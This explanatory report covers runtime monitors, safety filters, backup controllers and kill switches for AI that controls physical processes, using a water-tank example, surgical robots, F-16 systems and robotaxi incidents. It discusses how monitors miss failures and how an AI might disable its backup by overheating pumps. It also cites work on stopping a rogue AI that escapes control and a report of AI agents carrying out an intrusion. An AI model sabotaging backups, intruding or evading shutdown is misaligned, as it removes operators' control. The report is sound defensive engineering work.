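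The best figures come from surgical robots. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, also trained a world model on successful demonstrations. Their monitor scores how well the latest image fits what normally follows the preceding images and the commands sent since. They tested it on 320 failed and 80 successful runs of four tasks, two simulated and two on a real robot with synthetic tissue. Using the camera on the robot's wrist, it caught 95.6% of the failures and raised false alarms on 2.5% of the successes. It detected failures an average of 0.98 seconds after they began.

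Detection depended heavily on the camera and the scoring method, details that a buyer might overlook. With a fixed camera, the same method caught only 46.2% of failures. With the wrist camera and the same world model, scoring plain prediction error caught 19.7%, and a version of Ward's uncertainty score caught 4.1%. The researchers had deliberately caused 230 of the failures, for example by making the gripper open. The monitor caught 98.7% of those and 87.8% of the failures that arose naturally. The second figure is probably the better guide to real use. A general-purpose vision-language model given the video caught about a fifth of the failures and raised false alarms on 12.5% or 16.2% of the successes, depending on the camera.

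Most of these monitors use conformal prediction, which sets the threshold from a sample of successful runs. Huang and colleagues recorded the highest score in each of 19 successful runs and used the highest of these as the threshold. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so the chance that it ranks first and causes a false alarm is at most one in twenty.

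The reasoning is sound, but the guarantee only covers conditions like those of the sample. Ward and colleagues warn that worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in operator behaviour all weaken it. The guarantee also applies per run, but a water tank operates continuously. If the waterworks counted each day as a run, a 5% limit would allow false alarms on about 18 days a year.

### Detectors trained on failures

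A team that has recordings of failures can train a detector to recognise them. *SAFE* (2025) did this for vision-language-action models, which control a robot using camera images and an instruction in words. The detector is a small network that uses the model's internal activity to score how likely the task is to fail. It adds less than a millisecond to each step. The internal activity during failures looked similar across different tasks, so a detector trained on some tasks might also work on others.

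The detector had some success on simulated tasks that it had not trained on. Its better version had, on average, a 78% chance of scoring a failed run higher than a successful one. Guessing would give 50%, and the best alternative averaged about four points less than the detector.

*FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) later retested SAFE under harder conditions, using three of ten tasks for training instead of the original seven. On new tasks, the same version of SAFE scored 68%, 70% and 55% on three robot models, compared with 73%, 80% and 73% in the original tests. FAIL-Detect's best score ranged from 55% to 81% in the retest. The experiments differ in more than the number of training tasks, but the drop in SAFE's scores suggests that these detectors need to learn from a wide variety of failures.

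Ma and colleagues blame part of the problem on labelling. SAFE's training treats every moment of a failed run as a failure, even those when the robot was still doing well. They went through the recordings frame by frame to mark where each robot first went wrong, then used these labels to train their own detector on 15% of the runs from the training tasks. It scored 82% and 83% on two of the robot models. On the third it scored 50%, which is no better than guessing, and a second version of the detector reached only 56%.

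The detector tended to raise the alarm slightly before the moment people had marked. But early alarms are of little use without a low false-alarm rate. As *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out, a detector that immediately flags every run has an excellent detection time but is useless.

A trained detector can also miss failures unlike those in its training. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes a monitor for a robot handling cups. The monitor caught all six failures at the second cup but missed all four at the first, because those runs stopped before the robot reached any state the monitor had learned. Results were better in *RoboMonitor* (2026), where a real robot packed reels and used the alarms to start a recovery routine. The monitor caught 15 of 18 failures, and the robot recovered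 from 13 of them without help.

| Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, wrist camera | 306 of 320 | 2 in 80 successful runs | 0.98 seconds on average |
| Huang and colleagues, fixed camera | 148 of 320 | 0 in 80 successful runs | |
| *RoboMonitor*, real robot | 15 of 18 | 0 in 40 trials | about 0.2 seconds of computing per check |
| *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, cups | 8 of 14 | 1 in 8 successful runs | |

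Robot failures tend to show within seconds because something slips or stops moving. Detection can take far longer on computer networks. For example, OpenAI says it concluded only on 20 July 2026 that its AI agents had probably carried out an intrusion at another company on 11–13 July.

The larger obstacle to training a detector for the tank is that a well-run waterworks has few failures on record. Its engineers could simulate more, but only ones they had thought of, so the simulations would have the same gaps as the list of hazards.

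### How many alarms are real

A false-alarm rate of a few per cent is a serious problem if it applies to every check on equipment that runs all year. A monitor that checks the tank once a minute makes 525,600 checks a year. Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check, a brake that acts on every alarm would trip falsely about 526 times a year. If the AI fails twice a year and the monitor catches both failures, only 2 of about 528 trips are real, or under 0.4%. Improving the detection rate wouldn't help, because the monitor already catches every failure in this example.

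The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0004% per check for half of the trips to be real. To establish this with 95% confidence, the company would need nearly 800,000 independent checks without a false alarm, which would take a year and a half of running. The robot tests are much too small to support such claims. Forty trials without a false alarm, as in *RoboMonitor*, are compatible with a true rate of up to about 7% per trial.

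The simplest remedy is to require three alarms in a row before the brake trips. If the errors are independent, the chance of three consecutive false alarms is 0.1% cubed, or one in a billion, and the brake would trip falsely about once every 1,900 years. This adds two minutes of delay, which is acceptable when the tank takes 30 minutes to overflow.

Errors are rarely independent, though. A sticking sensor or a hot afternoon that causes one false alarm will probably still be there a minute later. If each false alarm has an even chance of being followed by another, the 526 false alarms come in about 263 bursts, and a quarter of the bursts last three checks or more. That leaves about 66 false trips a year, so only 3% of trips are real. A longer delay would remove more false trips, but a sensor that sticks for a whole day will outlast any delay that is safe for the tank.

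Requiring two different monitors to agree works better if they make different mistakes, but it also misses real failures. When Huang and colleagues required both cameras to raise an alarm, false alarms fell from 2.5% to zero, but detection fell from 95.6% to 45.6% because the fixed camera missed so many failures. Accepting an alarm from either camera caught 96.2% of failures with no extra false alarms in that test. However, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), which combines a detector for erratic movement with one for lack of progress, warns that acting on an alarm from either can increase false alarms.

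A designer can also limit the chance of a false alarm over a whole period instead of at each check. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) does this for controllers with a barrier certificate, a learned function meant to show that the system will stay within safe bounds. The monitor accumulates evidence against the certificate at every step. If the certificate is valid, the chance of any alarm during the whole episode stays below a limit the designer chooses, however many checks the monitor makes.

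### When to trip and when to alert

Whether 526 false trips a year are too many depends on how much harm each one does. The brake trips falsely 263 times for every real failure, so it is worth having if one overflow would do more harm than 263 false trips. This could well be true if a false trip only means that a simple controller matches inflow to demand for ten minutes. It is unlikely if each trip wakes an engineer, and staff who have had hundreds of false alarms may also stop responding to real ones.

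Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, turned this comparison into a formula for robots that stop and start again after an alarm. With its terms grouped together, the highest false-alarm rate at which stopping pays is

> f* = p / (1 − p) × d × s / c

where *p* is the share of runs that fail, *d* is the share of failures that set off an alarm, *s* is the cost saved by cutting a failing run short, and *c* is the extra cost of interrupting a run that would have succeeded. If one run in ten fails, the monitor catches every failure, and each catch saves a fifth of what a false alarm costs, then f* is about 2.2%.

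In simulations, even an ideal detector that spotted every failure at once would be worth using only if it raised false alarms on no more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs, which is below the 5% designers often aim for. The real monitors passed standard measures of accuracy and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons, but acting on their alarms was better than never intervening in none of 15 cases.

Those failures only wasted time, since every one ended with the robot running out of its allotted steps. Where a failure floods a street or injures someone, *s* is far larger, and the brake can raise many more false alarms and still be worthwhile. The result is a reason not to judge a monitor by its accuracy alone, but it gives little reason to leave a dangerous process without a brake.

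The researchers also restarted each failed run from saved points to find out what could still have rescued it. With one of the two robot models, 14 of 66 failed runs had a point from which the robot had at least an even chance of succeeding if it simply carried on. Adding a scripted recovery, in which the robot paused, let go and backed off before trying again, raised this to 34 runs. In other settings the same script made matters worse. An alarm's usefulness therefore depends on the response it triggers, so designers should test the two together.

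An automatic safety brake is easiest to justify when harm will arrive before a person can act and a needless activation does little damage. A walking robot about to fall meets both conditions. The monitor in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) hands control to a balancing program when it predicts a fall the robot can't recover from, or when its prediction is too uncertain. It predicted every fall and raised no false alarms during undisturbed walking or gentle pushes. A surgical robot is a harder case, because stopping with a needle in the tissue could itself cause injury.

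The tank's 1,100 m³ limit should trip the brake automatically, because a person alerted only then would act too late, and because switching to an inflow that matches demand is safe even if the alarm is false. A mismatch between the command and the pump flow can start as an alert, since it sounds after three minutes and the automatic trip still applies if nobody responds. The CUSUM alarm for a slow rise should also be an alert, because there are still hours to find out whether the pumps or a meter are at fault.

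An unfamiliar-input alarm should normally be an alert too. During the festival, it would correctly detect unusual demand, and someone should look, but unusual demand doesn't establish that the AI's commands are wrong. If the tank then falls to 400 m³ and the AI still commands less water than the town draws, it has broken a written constraint, and the brake can act without waiting for anyone to interpret the alarm.

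## Blocking harmful commands before they take effect

A brake that acts only after the AI has broken a constraint has to undo whatever the command has already started. Microsoft asked for avoidance as well as detection. A safety filter provides avoidance by checking each command against the state of the process before the pumps carry it out.

Engineers call this approach run-time assurance. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the designer separates safety from performance. The designer proves that a simple component between the main controller and the machine will keep the machine within its limits. The designer then doesn't have to prove that the main controller is safe, so it can be a neural network, a complicated program or a human pilot.

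### Switching to a trusted backup

The Simplex architecture blocks harmful commands by switching between two controllers. An untrusted primary controller runs the process as long as its commands pass a check. If a command fails the check, the system sends a trusted backup controller's command instead.

A state is safe only if the backup can still keep the process within its limits from there on, so checking that the process is within its limits now is not enough. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit the wall yet but can't avoid it. The same can happen with the tank. Suppose it contains 1,190 m³, the pumps are running at 1,100 m³ an hour and the town is drawing 500. Another 15 m³ flows in while the pumps slow down, so the tank will overflow whatever anyone does.

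The filter can check a command by simulating it. It works out where the process would be after one more step under the AI's command, then predicts what would happen if the backup took over at that point. Suppose the AI makes a decision every five minutes and asks for another five minutes at full inflow. The tank would gain 50 m³ in that time and another 15 m³ while the backup slows the pumps, so the filter accepts the command only if the tank holds 1,135 m³ or less.

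The alternative is to calculate the set of safe states in advance and check whether each new state is in it. This needs less computing during operation, but for complicated machines the calculation may be impossible or miss many safe states. Simulation handles complex machines better, but its predictions become less reliable the further ahead they run.

The designer also has to decide when the AI gets control back. If the AI regains control as soon as the check passes, the two controllers may alternate rapidly and wear out the pumps. A latched design keeps the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as a person inspecting the problem and returning control to the AI.

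Machine-learning researchers often call a filter a shield, particularly when it also operates during training. A shield may remove unsafe actions before the AI chooses, or correct an unsafe choice before it takes effect. Either way, an AI could learn to run the tank by trial and error without flooding the street. But it may never learn to avoid overflows by itself, so removing the shield after training would be risky.

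### Using up the margin gradually

Simplex leaves the AI alone until the last moment and then replaces its command entirely. A control barrier function allows a gentler intervention. It is a formula, *h*, for the margin left before a limit, and it is positive inside the safe region and zero at the edge. For overflow, *h* is 1,200 minus the volume *V*. When a controller acts in steps, the filter can require that

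> h(next step) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(now)

where γ is the largest share of the margin that one step may use up. If γ is 20%, every step has to leave at least 80% of the margin it started with. The tank can then get closer and closer to 1,200 m³ but never reach it.

Five minutes is a twelfth of an hour, so the volume changes by (inflow − demand) / 12 in each step. Putting this into the condition gives

> inflow ≤ demand + 12 × 0.2 × (1,200 − V)

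| Volume | Margin | Most the tank may gain in one step | Highest inflow if demand is 500 m³/h | Highest inflow if demand is 200 m³/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 m³ | 300 m³ | 60 m³ | 1,100 m³/h (the pumps' maximum) | 920 m³/h |
| 1,050 m³ | 150 m³ | 30 m³ | 860 m³/h | 560 m³/h |
| 1,150 m³ | 50 m³ | 10 m³ | 620 m³/h | 320 m³/h |

The filter passes any command at or below the limit and reduces any higher command to the limit. If there were several pumps and valves, the filter would solve a small optimisation problem at each step to find the permitted combination closest to the AI's command.

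Suppose demand is 500 m³ an hour and the AI insists on full inflow from 900 m³. The filter first intervenes above 950 m³. After 30 minutes, when an unfiltered tank would overflow, this one holds about 1,118 m³. (The calculation ignores the short time the pumps take to change speed.)

The choice of γ determines how early the filter intervenes. At 100%, the filter would still allow full inflow at a volume of 1,150 m³, while at 5% it would limit the AI to 680 m³ an hour even at 900 m³. To enforce the waterworks' written constraint against any further filling above 1,100 m³, the designer would replace 1,200 with 1,100 in the formula. A second barrier, with *h* equal to the volume minus 300, would set a minimum inflow to keep the mains under pressure.

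### When the model is wrong

The guarantee fails if the formula uses the wrong figure for the town's demand. Suppose demand falls to 200 m³ an hour at night but the filter still uses 500. When the tank holds 1,150 m³, the filter allows an inflow of 620 m³ an hour, calculating that the tank will gain 10 m³ in five minutes. The tank actually gains 35 m³ and reaches 1,185. The filter then allows 536 m³ an hour, which would add 28 m³ over the next five minutes, and the tank overflows in less than three.

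Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees derived from a model no longer hold when the real system departs significantly from it. The usual remedy is to plan for a range of possible behaviour. If the town's demand never falls below 200 m³ an hour, a filter that always assumes this demand will prevent the overflow. But when the town is drawing 500 m³ an hour, the AI could never fill the tank beyond 1,075 m³, because at that volume the filter allows no more water in than the town takes out. Using a live reading of demand avoids this loss of storage, but makes the filter depend on the demand meter.

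### Cooling data centres and buildings

By 2018, Google had an AI controlling the cooling of several data centres. An earlier version had only made recommendations, which operators found took too much work to carry out. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the newer system. Every five minutes, a cloud-based AI takes readings from thousands of sensors, predicts the effects of possible actions and sends back those with the lowest predicted energy use.

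An AI system that controls data centre equipment has eight safety mechanisms. Two apply before a command takes effect. The AI discards actions it has low confidence in, and the remaining ones must pass two sets of constraints, one in the cloud and another in the data centre's own control system. The cloud and the site stay in constant communication, and a monitor checks for violations. If the AI violates a constraint, the system automatically switches to a neutral state, smoothly enough to avoid jolting the equipment. Conventional rules serve as a backup, and operators can override the AI at any time.

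Energy use per unit of cooling was 12% lower than the historical baseline at launch and around 30% lower nine months later. Google deliberately limited the AI to a narrow operating range, which reduced the savings. Gamble and Gao say the system was operating safely, but they don't say how often a check rejected a command or the backup took over. So their figures are better evidence that a constrained AI can still be useful than that the constraints prevented accidents.

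*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes later trials of an AI at a university and at a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. Google and its AI company DeepMind ran the trials with Trane, which supplies building controls. The AI had to respect 59 constraints on its commands and 24 on the resulting sensor readings.

The two kinds of constraint need different checks. Software can compare a command with a fixed limit exactly, but it has to predict a future temperature. At each five-minute step, the AI sampled about 100,000 commands that met the first kind of constraint. A group of neural networks then predicted the consequences of each. The software discarded a command if the average prediction, plus an allowance for how much the networks disagreed, crossed a limit. It usually chose the remaining command with the lowest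 predicted energy use, again allowing for disagreement among the networks. The building's own control system ran further safety checks and could change the command.

Each trial lasted three months, and the AI and Trane's existing controller generally ran on alternate days. The AI used 9% less energy than the existing controller at one site and 13% less at the other. Both controllers sometimes violated the sensor constraints, about equally often. Luo and colleagues found it impossible to guarantee that future readings would stay within limits, and they designed the system to keep them there only if its predictions were right.

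They also found that models trained on the historical data often predicted well without using the commands, because the existing controller had given many of the same commands throughout that data. Ordinary accuracy tests would miss this fault, but a filter built on such a model would forecast the same temperature whether the AI turned the cooling up or down. The team caught the fault by changing one command at a time and comparing the model's response with what engineers expected.

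The public evidence had not grown much by 2026. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the building trials as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from deployed cooling systems has lagged behind the algorithms. It is unclear whether Google still runs the 2018 controller in its original form.

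### Keeping fighter aircraft off the ground

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has a much longer record, although the controller it overrides is a human pilot. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery now, and compares that path with a digital terrain map plus a safety buffer. When the path meets the buffer, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. This is a Simplex design with a single backup manoeuvre.

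Hobbs and colleagues recount a case from May 2016, when a student pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Cockpit warnings sounded and the instructor radioed three times, but the unconscious pilot couldn't respond. Auto GCAS acted at about the time of the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

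Auto GCAS's developers ranked preventing collisions third among its requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The system does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, if the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre, or if equipment it depends on has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off.

To decide how late an automatic recovery system could act, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. They set the threshold at 1.5 seconds before the last moment when the aircraft could still recover. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so a system that acts only after that point doesn't get in the way. This was essential to pilots' trust, and one told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off.

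The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop Auto GCAS, credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. According to AFRL's undated summary, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, 75% of F-16 fatalities come from flying a working aircraft into the ground, and Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these. The F-35 has had it since 2019. F-16s still use it, and the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that engineers are expanding and upgrading it.

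### Letting an AI fly

The X-62A is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that the Air Force uses to test AI pilots. DARPA (2023), the US military's research agency, reported that AI agents from four organisations had flown it with a safety pilot aboard. The aircraft also has automatic limits, called safety trips, that protect it from dangerous commands.

By September 2023, AI agents were flying mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports 21 test flights, more than 100,000 changed lines of flight-critical software, and aircraft flying within about 2,000 feet of each other. Changing that much software would normally require extensive new safety testing. A safety pilot told The Air Current that the team did not change the safety trips while it gave the aircraft to "completely unproven robots", and that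 it rated every test as no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying. An official quoted by AFRL said the team could revise an agent and fly it again within hours.

AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports that the safety pilots had an on/off switch but never had to take over. According to DARPA, the aircraft also never broke the norms human pilots follow for safe flight (Breaking Defense, 2024). This is encouraging, but 21 flights without a takeover are statistically compatible with a takeover rate of up to about 13%.

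In 2026 the X-62A was still a test aircraft, partway through an upgrade that will add a new radar and more computing power. In April the Test Pilot School tested enhanced safety rules meant to keep the AI within limits set by the user, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts over eight flights, using live data from an infrared sensor. AI agents have also begun flying standard F-16s fitted with a special kit. DARPA (2026) says a pilot stays in the cockpit and can flip a switch to change between human and AI control.

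### Whether the AI itself has to be safe

The X-62A team relied on the argument that an AI can control a dangerous process without being safe itself, provided that the system around it is safe. Winther and Fredriksen (2025) make this argument for physical systems in general in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*. The argument is attractive because the usual ways of certifying software don't suit AI. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) explains that safety arguments traditionally rely on proving that a system behaves predictably and safely in everything it does, and that developers don't build AI components by the methods those arguments assume.

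Suppose the process starts in a state from which the backup can keep it safe. The filter accepts a command only if it will lead to another such state. Otherwise the backup takes over and, by assumption, keeps the process safe. The same reasoning applies at every later step. It doesn't depend on how the AI chooses its commands, so developers can retrain or replace the AI without repeating the proof.

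But someone has to specify what "safe" means, and in the building trials this was hard even for experts. Luo and colleagues found that facility managers could easily tell whether a given situation was unacceptable, but had great difficulty listing every constraint in advance. Some combinations of the constraints they did list left no permitted command at all, and others were so tight that the existing controller broke them too. It is much more reasonable to assume that "safe" can be specified in advance for Auto GCAS, where the main hazard is the ground and a map shows where it is.

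The backup must also be able to recover from every state the filter allows. For the tank, this fails if the pumps stick, because changing the command then has no effect. It also fails if a large fire during the festival raises demand to 1,300 m³ an hour. The pumps can deliver only 1,100, so the tank would lose 200 m³ an hour even at full inflow. A designer can handle some of these cases with a larger reserve, but should also decide what the filter does when no command passes.

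The AI might also damage the backup's ability to recover. It could stop and restart the pumps until the motors overheat, leaving the backup without working pumps even if every command passed a check on the tank's volume. Winther and Fredriksen therefore require proof that neither the AI nor the monitor can make the backup fail. For the tank, the filter would also have to enforce the 15-minute wait between restarts.

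For most infrastructure, the weakest of the three premises is that the filter has the true state of the process. Auto GCAS needs accurate satellite positioning and an accurate terrain map, according to AFRL, and it checks that the equipment it depends on is working. Sensors in buildings and waterworks often get less attention. In the building trials, temperature readings drifted over time and then jumped when someone recalibrated the sensors. If the tank's level sensor sticks at 600 m³, the filter will keep calculating a margin of 600 m³ and allow full inflow until the street floods.

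These errors are more likely to matter when the AI optimises. The cheapest way to cool a building is often to cool it as little as the constraints permit, so the AI tends to choose commands near the edge of what the filter allows. Even a small error in the model can then put the process over the limit. An ordinary controller might run for years well inside the same limits without exposing the error.

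Winther and Fredriksen prefer designs that keep an existing, independent safety function underneath the AI and its monitor. The AI's errors then mainly affect reliability, because a bad command that gets past the monitor triggers the safety function and interrupts service instead of causing harm. Without that function, the monitor and backup must provide all the safety. Whether they can do this depends on how quickly the process changes.

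The tank's level changes slowly enough for either design to work, but the independent layer is cheap and would protect against the filter's worst errors. A float switch that turns off the pumps at 1,100 m³ doesn't need an estimate of demand or use the AI's level sensor. It would have stopped the night-time overflow before the tank reached 1,150 m³, provided the pumps still responded to it.

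## Disengaging, deactivating and reaching a safe state

A float switch that turns the pumps off prevents an overflow, but the town still needs water. Once a brake has ended the AI's control of the pumps, it also has to bring the tank to a safe state and keep it there.

### Five ways to stop an AI

People use "kill switch" for several different actions. For the tank, they differ mainly in what happens to the pumps:

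| Action | Effect on the AI | Effect on the pumps |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle | Can act only slowly or within narrow limits | Follow the AI between, say, 300 and 700 m³/h |
| Pause | Sends no new commands but keeps its memory and its place in the task | Follow the last command until it lapses |
| Disengage | May keep running, but its commands no longer reach the pumps | Follow the fallback controller |
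| Deactivate | Stops running | Follow the last command until it lapses |
| Cut power to the data centre | Stops running, along with everything else in the building | Follow the last command until it lapses |

Disengaging the AI puts another controller in charge. Pausing or deactivating it does not, and neither does a power cut, so in those cases the tank relies on the written constraint that any command lapses after two minutes.

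Whether to disengage or deactivate an AI can depend on what else it can reach. If it can affect the world only through the pumps, disengaging it is enough. Leaving it running also lets engineers see what it would have commanded next, which may help them find the fault. An agent with network access and passwords could do harm in other ways, so its operators should disengage it first, because that is quick, then deactivate it and cancel the passwords.

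*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts the options for stopping an AI by level. The levels run from the chips and buildings an AI needs to the software and network connections it acts through. Each level has an owner who is technically able to carry out the stop and who may be neither the AI's developer nor its user. A stop at any level can be narrow or broad. For example, a network operator can block one address or many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or every chip.

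Anyone ordering a stop has to know where the incident is coming from, which action would end it with the least disruption, who controls that action, how to contact them, and how to check that it worked. These questions are hard to answer during an emergency, but a waterworks can answer most of them beforehand. The AI's supplier controls the model, and another company may own the computers. The waterworks controls only the connection to the pumps, so its brake should act there.

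### Why cutting the power is slow

In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) found that US authorities cannot count on cutting the power to stop a rogue AI. They place disconnection from the electricity grid last of six escalating responses because it is the least precise and the most costly. The first five are monitoring, voluntary disconnection from the network, shutting down the model, shutting down the data centre, and forced disconnection from the network.

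They conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly if an AI escaped its operator's control today. The obstacles are both legal and physical. Officials would first have to find the right building. Running a model takes far less computing than training one, so it could be in many more places, and these are smaller and less conspicuous. Data centres also have their own backup power, which kept them running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection.

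Colgan and colleagues also accept that a power cut would probably fail against an agent that can move to other computers faster than people can detect it and issue an order. They argue for keeping the option for a middle range of incidents, in which officials can identify the hardware running a moderately dangerous AI but nobody can shut down the software.

A regional power cut could stop the tank's pumps if the waterworks has no generators, while the AI keeps sending commands from a data centre with backup power. Cutting the electricity at the waterworks would certainly stop the pumps, but in the most damaging way.

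### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories:

- Category 0 removes power from the motors immediately, and the machine comes to rest however it can.
- Category 1 uses the power to bring the machine to rest under control, then removes it.
- Category 2 brings the machine to rest under control and leaves the power on.

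An emergency stop has to be category 0 or category 1. This makes sense for a saw or a press, where the danger comes from powered movement and ends when the movement stops.

A category 0 stop could burst the town's water pipe. Suppose the pumps feed the tank through three kilometres of pipe, 600 mm across. At 1,100 m³ an hour, about 850 tonnes of water are moving through it at 1.1 metres a second. A pressure wave takes about six seconds to travel along the pipe and back. If the flow stops faster than that, the pressure changes by

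> Δp = ρ × a × Δv

where ρ is the density of water (1,000 kg per m³), *a* is the speed of the pressure wave (about 1,000 metres a second in this pipe) and Δv is the change in the water's speed. The result is about 11 bar, several times the pressure at a household tap. Next to the pumps the pressure first drops, sometimes so far that the water pulls apart and leaves a pocket of vapour. The pressure then jumps when the two columns of water slam back together.

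Slowing the pumps by 200 m³/h each minute, as in the earlier examples, changes the pressure by only about 0.1 bar, so the brake should use this ramp whenever possible. The ramp isn't possible when the electricity fails, so the waterworks also needs separate surge protection, such as a vessel of compressed air that keeps pushing water into the pipe for a while.

A category 1 stop avoids the surge but leaves the fallback controller with unpowered pumps. A category 2 stop keeps the pumps powered and ready to restart. But all three categories end with the machine at rest, and the tank can't stay that way for more than 72 minutes.

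Engineers distinguish between fail-safe and fail-operational designs. When a fail-safe system fails, it moves to a condition that is safe without any further control, as Otis's hoist did. A fail-operational system, such as an airliner's controls, has to keep working after a failure, perhaps less well, because stopping would be dangerous. Fail-operational design costs more, since it needs a second controller with its own sensors and power. For an AI, the second controller should not be another copy of the same model, because both copies would probably make the same mistake.

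The tank needs a combination, because its pumps can safely stop for a while but something must start them again. A simple level switch could run them at full flow when the volume falls to 700 m³ and turn them off when it reaches 1,000 m³. If the brake trips at 1,100 m³ with the pumps at full flow, the volume peaks at about 1,115 m³ while the pumps ramp down. The level switch starts them again about 50 minutes after they stop. They then run for about half an hour and rest for a little longer, repeating this cycle for as long as necessary. The town keeps its water supply but pays more for electricity, because the switch runs the pumps regardless of the price.

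### When moving to a safe state causes the harm

The equivalent of a safe state for self-driving cars is the "minimal risk condition". SAE J3016, the standard that classifies driving automation, defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite its name, the condition doesn't guarantee the lowest possible risk.

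On 2 October 2023 a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, tried to reach this condition after a collision in San Francisco. A human driver in the next lane had struck a pedestrian and thrown her into the Cruise car's path. Koopman pieced together what happened next from the external investigation that Cruise commissioned:

| Time after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and its software wrongly registers a side impact |
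| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car stops |
| 1.83 s | The car sets off again to pull over, dragging her underneath |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect and see the car already pulling over |
| 5.8 s | The software detects wheel slip and begins to slow the car |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest |

The car dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, and might have continued for up to 100 feet if the wheel hadn't slipped. The investigators identified no hardware or software failure. The software responded as designed to a side impact that hadn't happened. A left-side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software never classified them as a person.

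The emergency stop worked, although it came too late to prevent the collision. The manoeuvre meant to make the situation safer then caused additional harm. The car waited only a twentieth of a second before moving again, so nobody could have intervened. Koopman argues that it should at least have needed permission from remote staff to move.

A simpler rule that kept the car stationary after any collision until a person had checked would have been enough here. It doesn't depend on the software identifying the type of collision, which the software got wrong. A car with a scraped door will sometimes block a lane under this rule. That is a minor problem on a street with a 25 mph limit, but a stationary car on a motorway could cause a worse crash than the first one.

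### Fleets that stop together

Stopping to ask for help, the seemingly obvious alternative to Cruise's manoeuvre, can add to congestion. On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, turning off traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, at which drivers take turns, but according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a car may occasionally ask remote staff to confirm its choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that their requests formed a backlog, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

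Wang (2026) reports in *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Some accounts give a similar figure as the number of cars, but one car can stop several times. SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, counts at least 63 cases in which someone had to tow a car or drive it away. That is about 4% of the stoppages, so most of the cars were able to move again without this help. But SFCTA says at least three cars hindered the emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

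According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's line for first responders. The company told a city hearing in March that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. If all 70 are on duty and each request takes a minute, they can handle 70 requests a minute, which is enough on an ordinary day. If 100 requests arrive every minute, the queue grows by 30 a minute, and after ten minutes a new request waits more than four minutes. Cars that wait for an operator as a precaution can then block a street.

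In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith says the jams show why the definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard. He doubts that a car should be classed as able to drive without human backup if it simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car separately.

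Waymo eventually suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. This was a much better safe state for a fleet than hundreds of separate pauses. The company has since given the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". That should shorten the queue, but the cars will also make more decisions without confirmation in the unusual conditions where the confirmations were meant to help.

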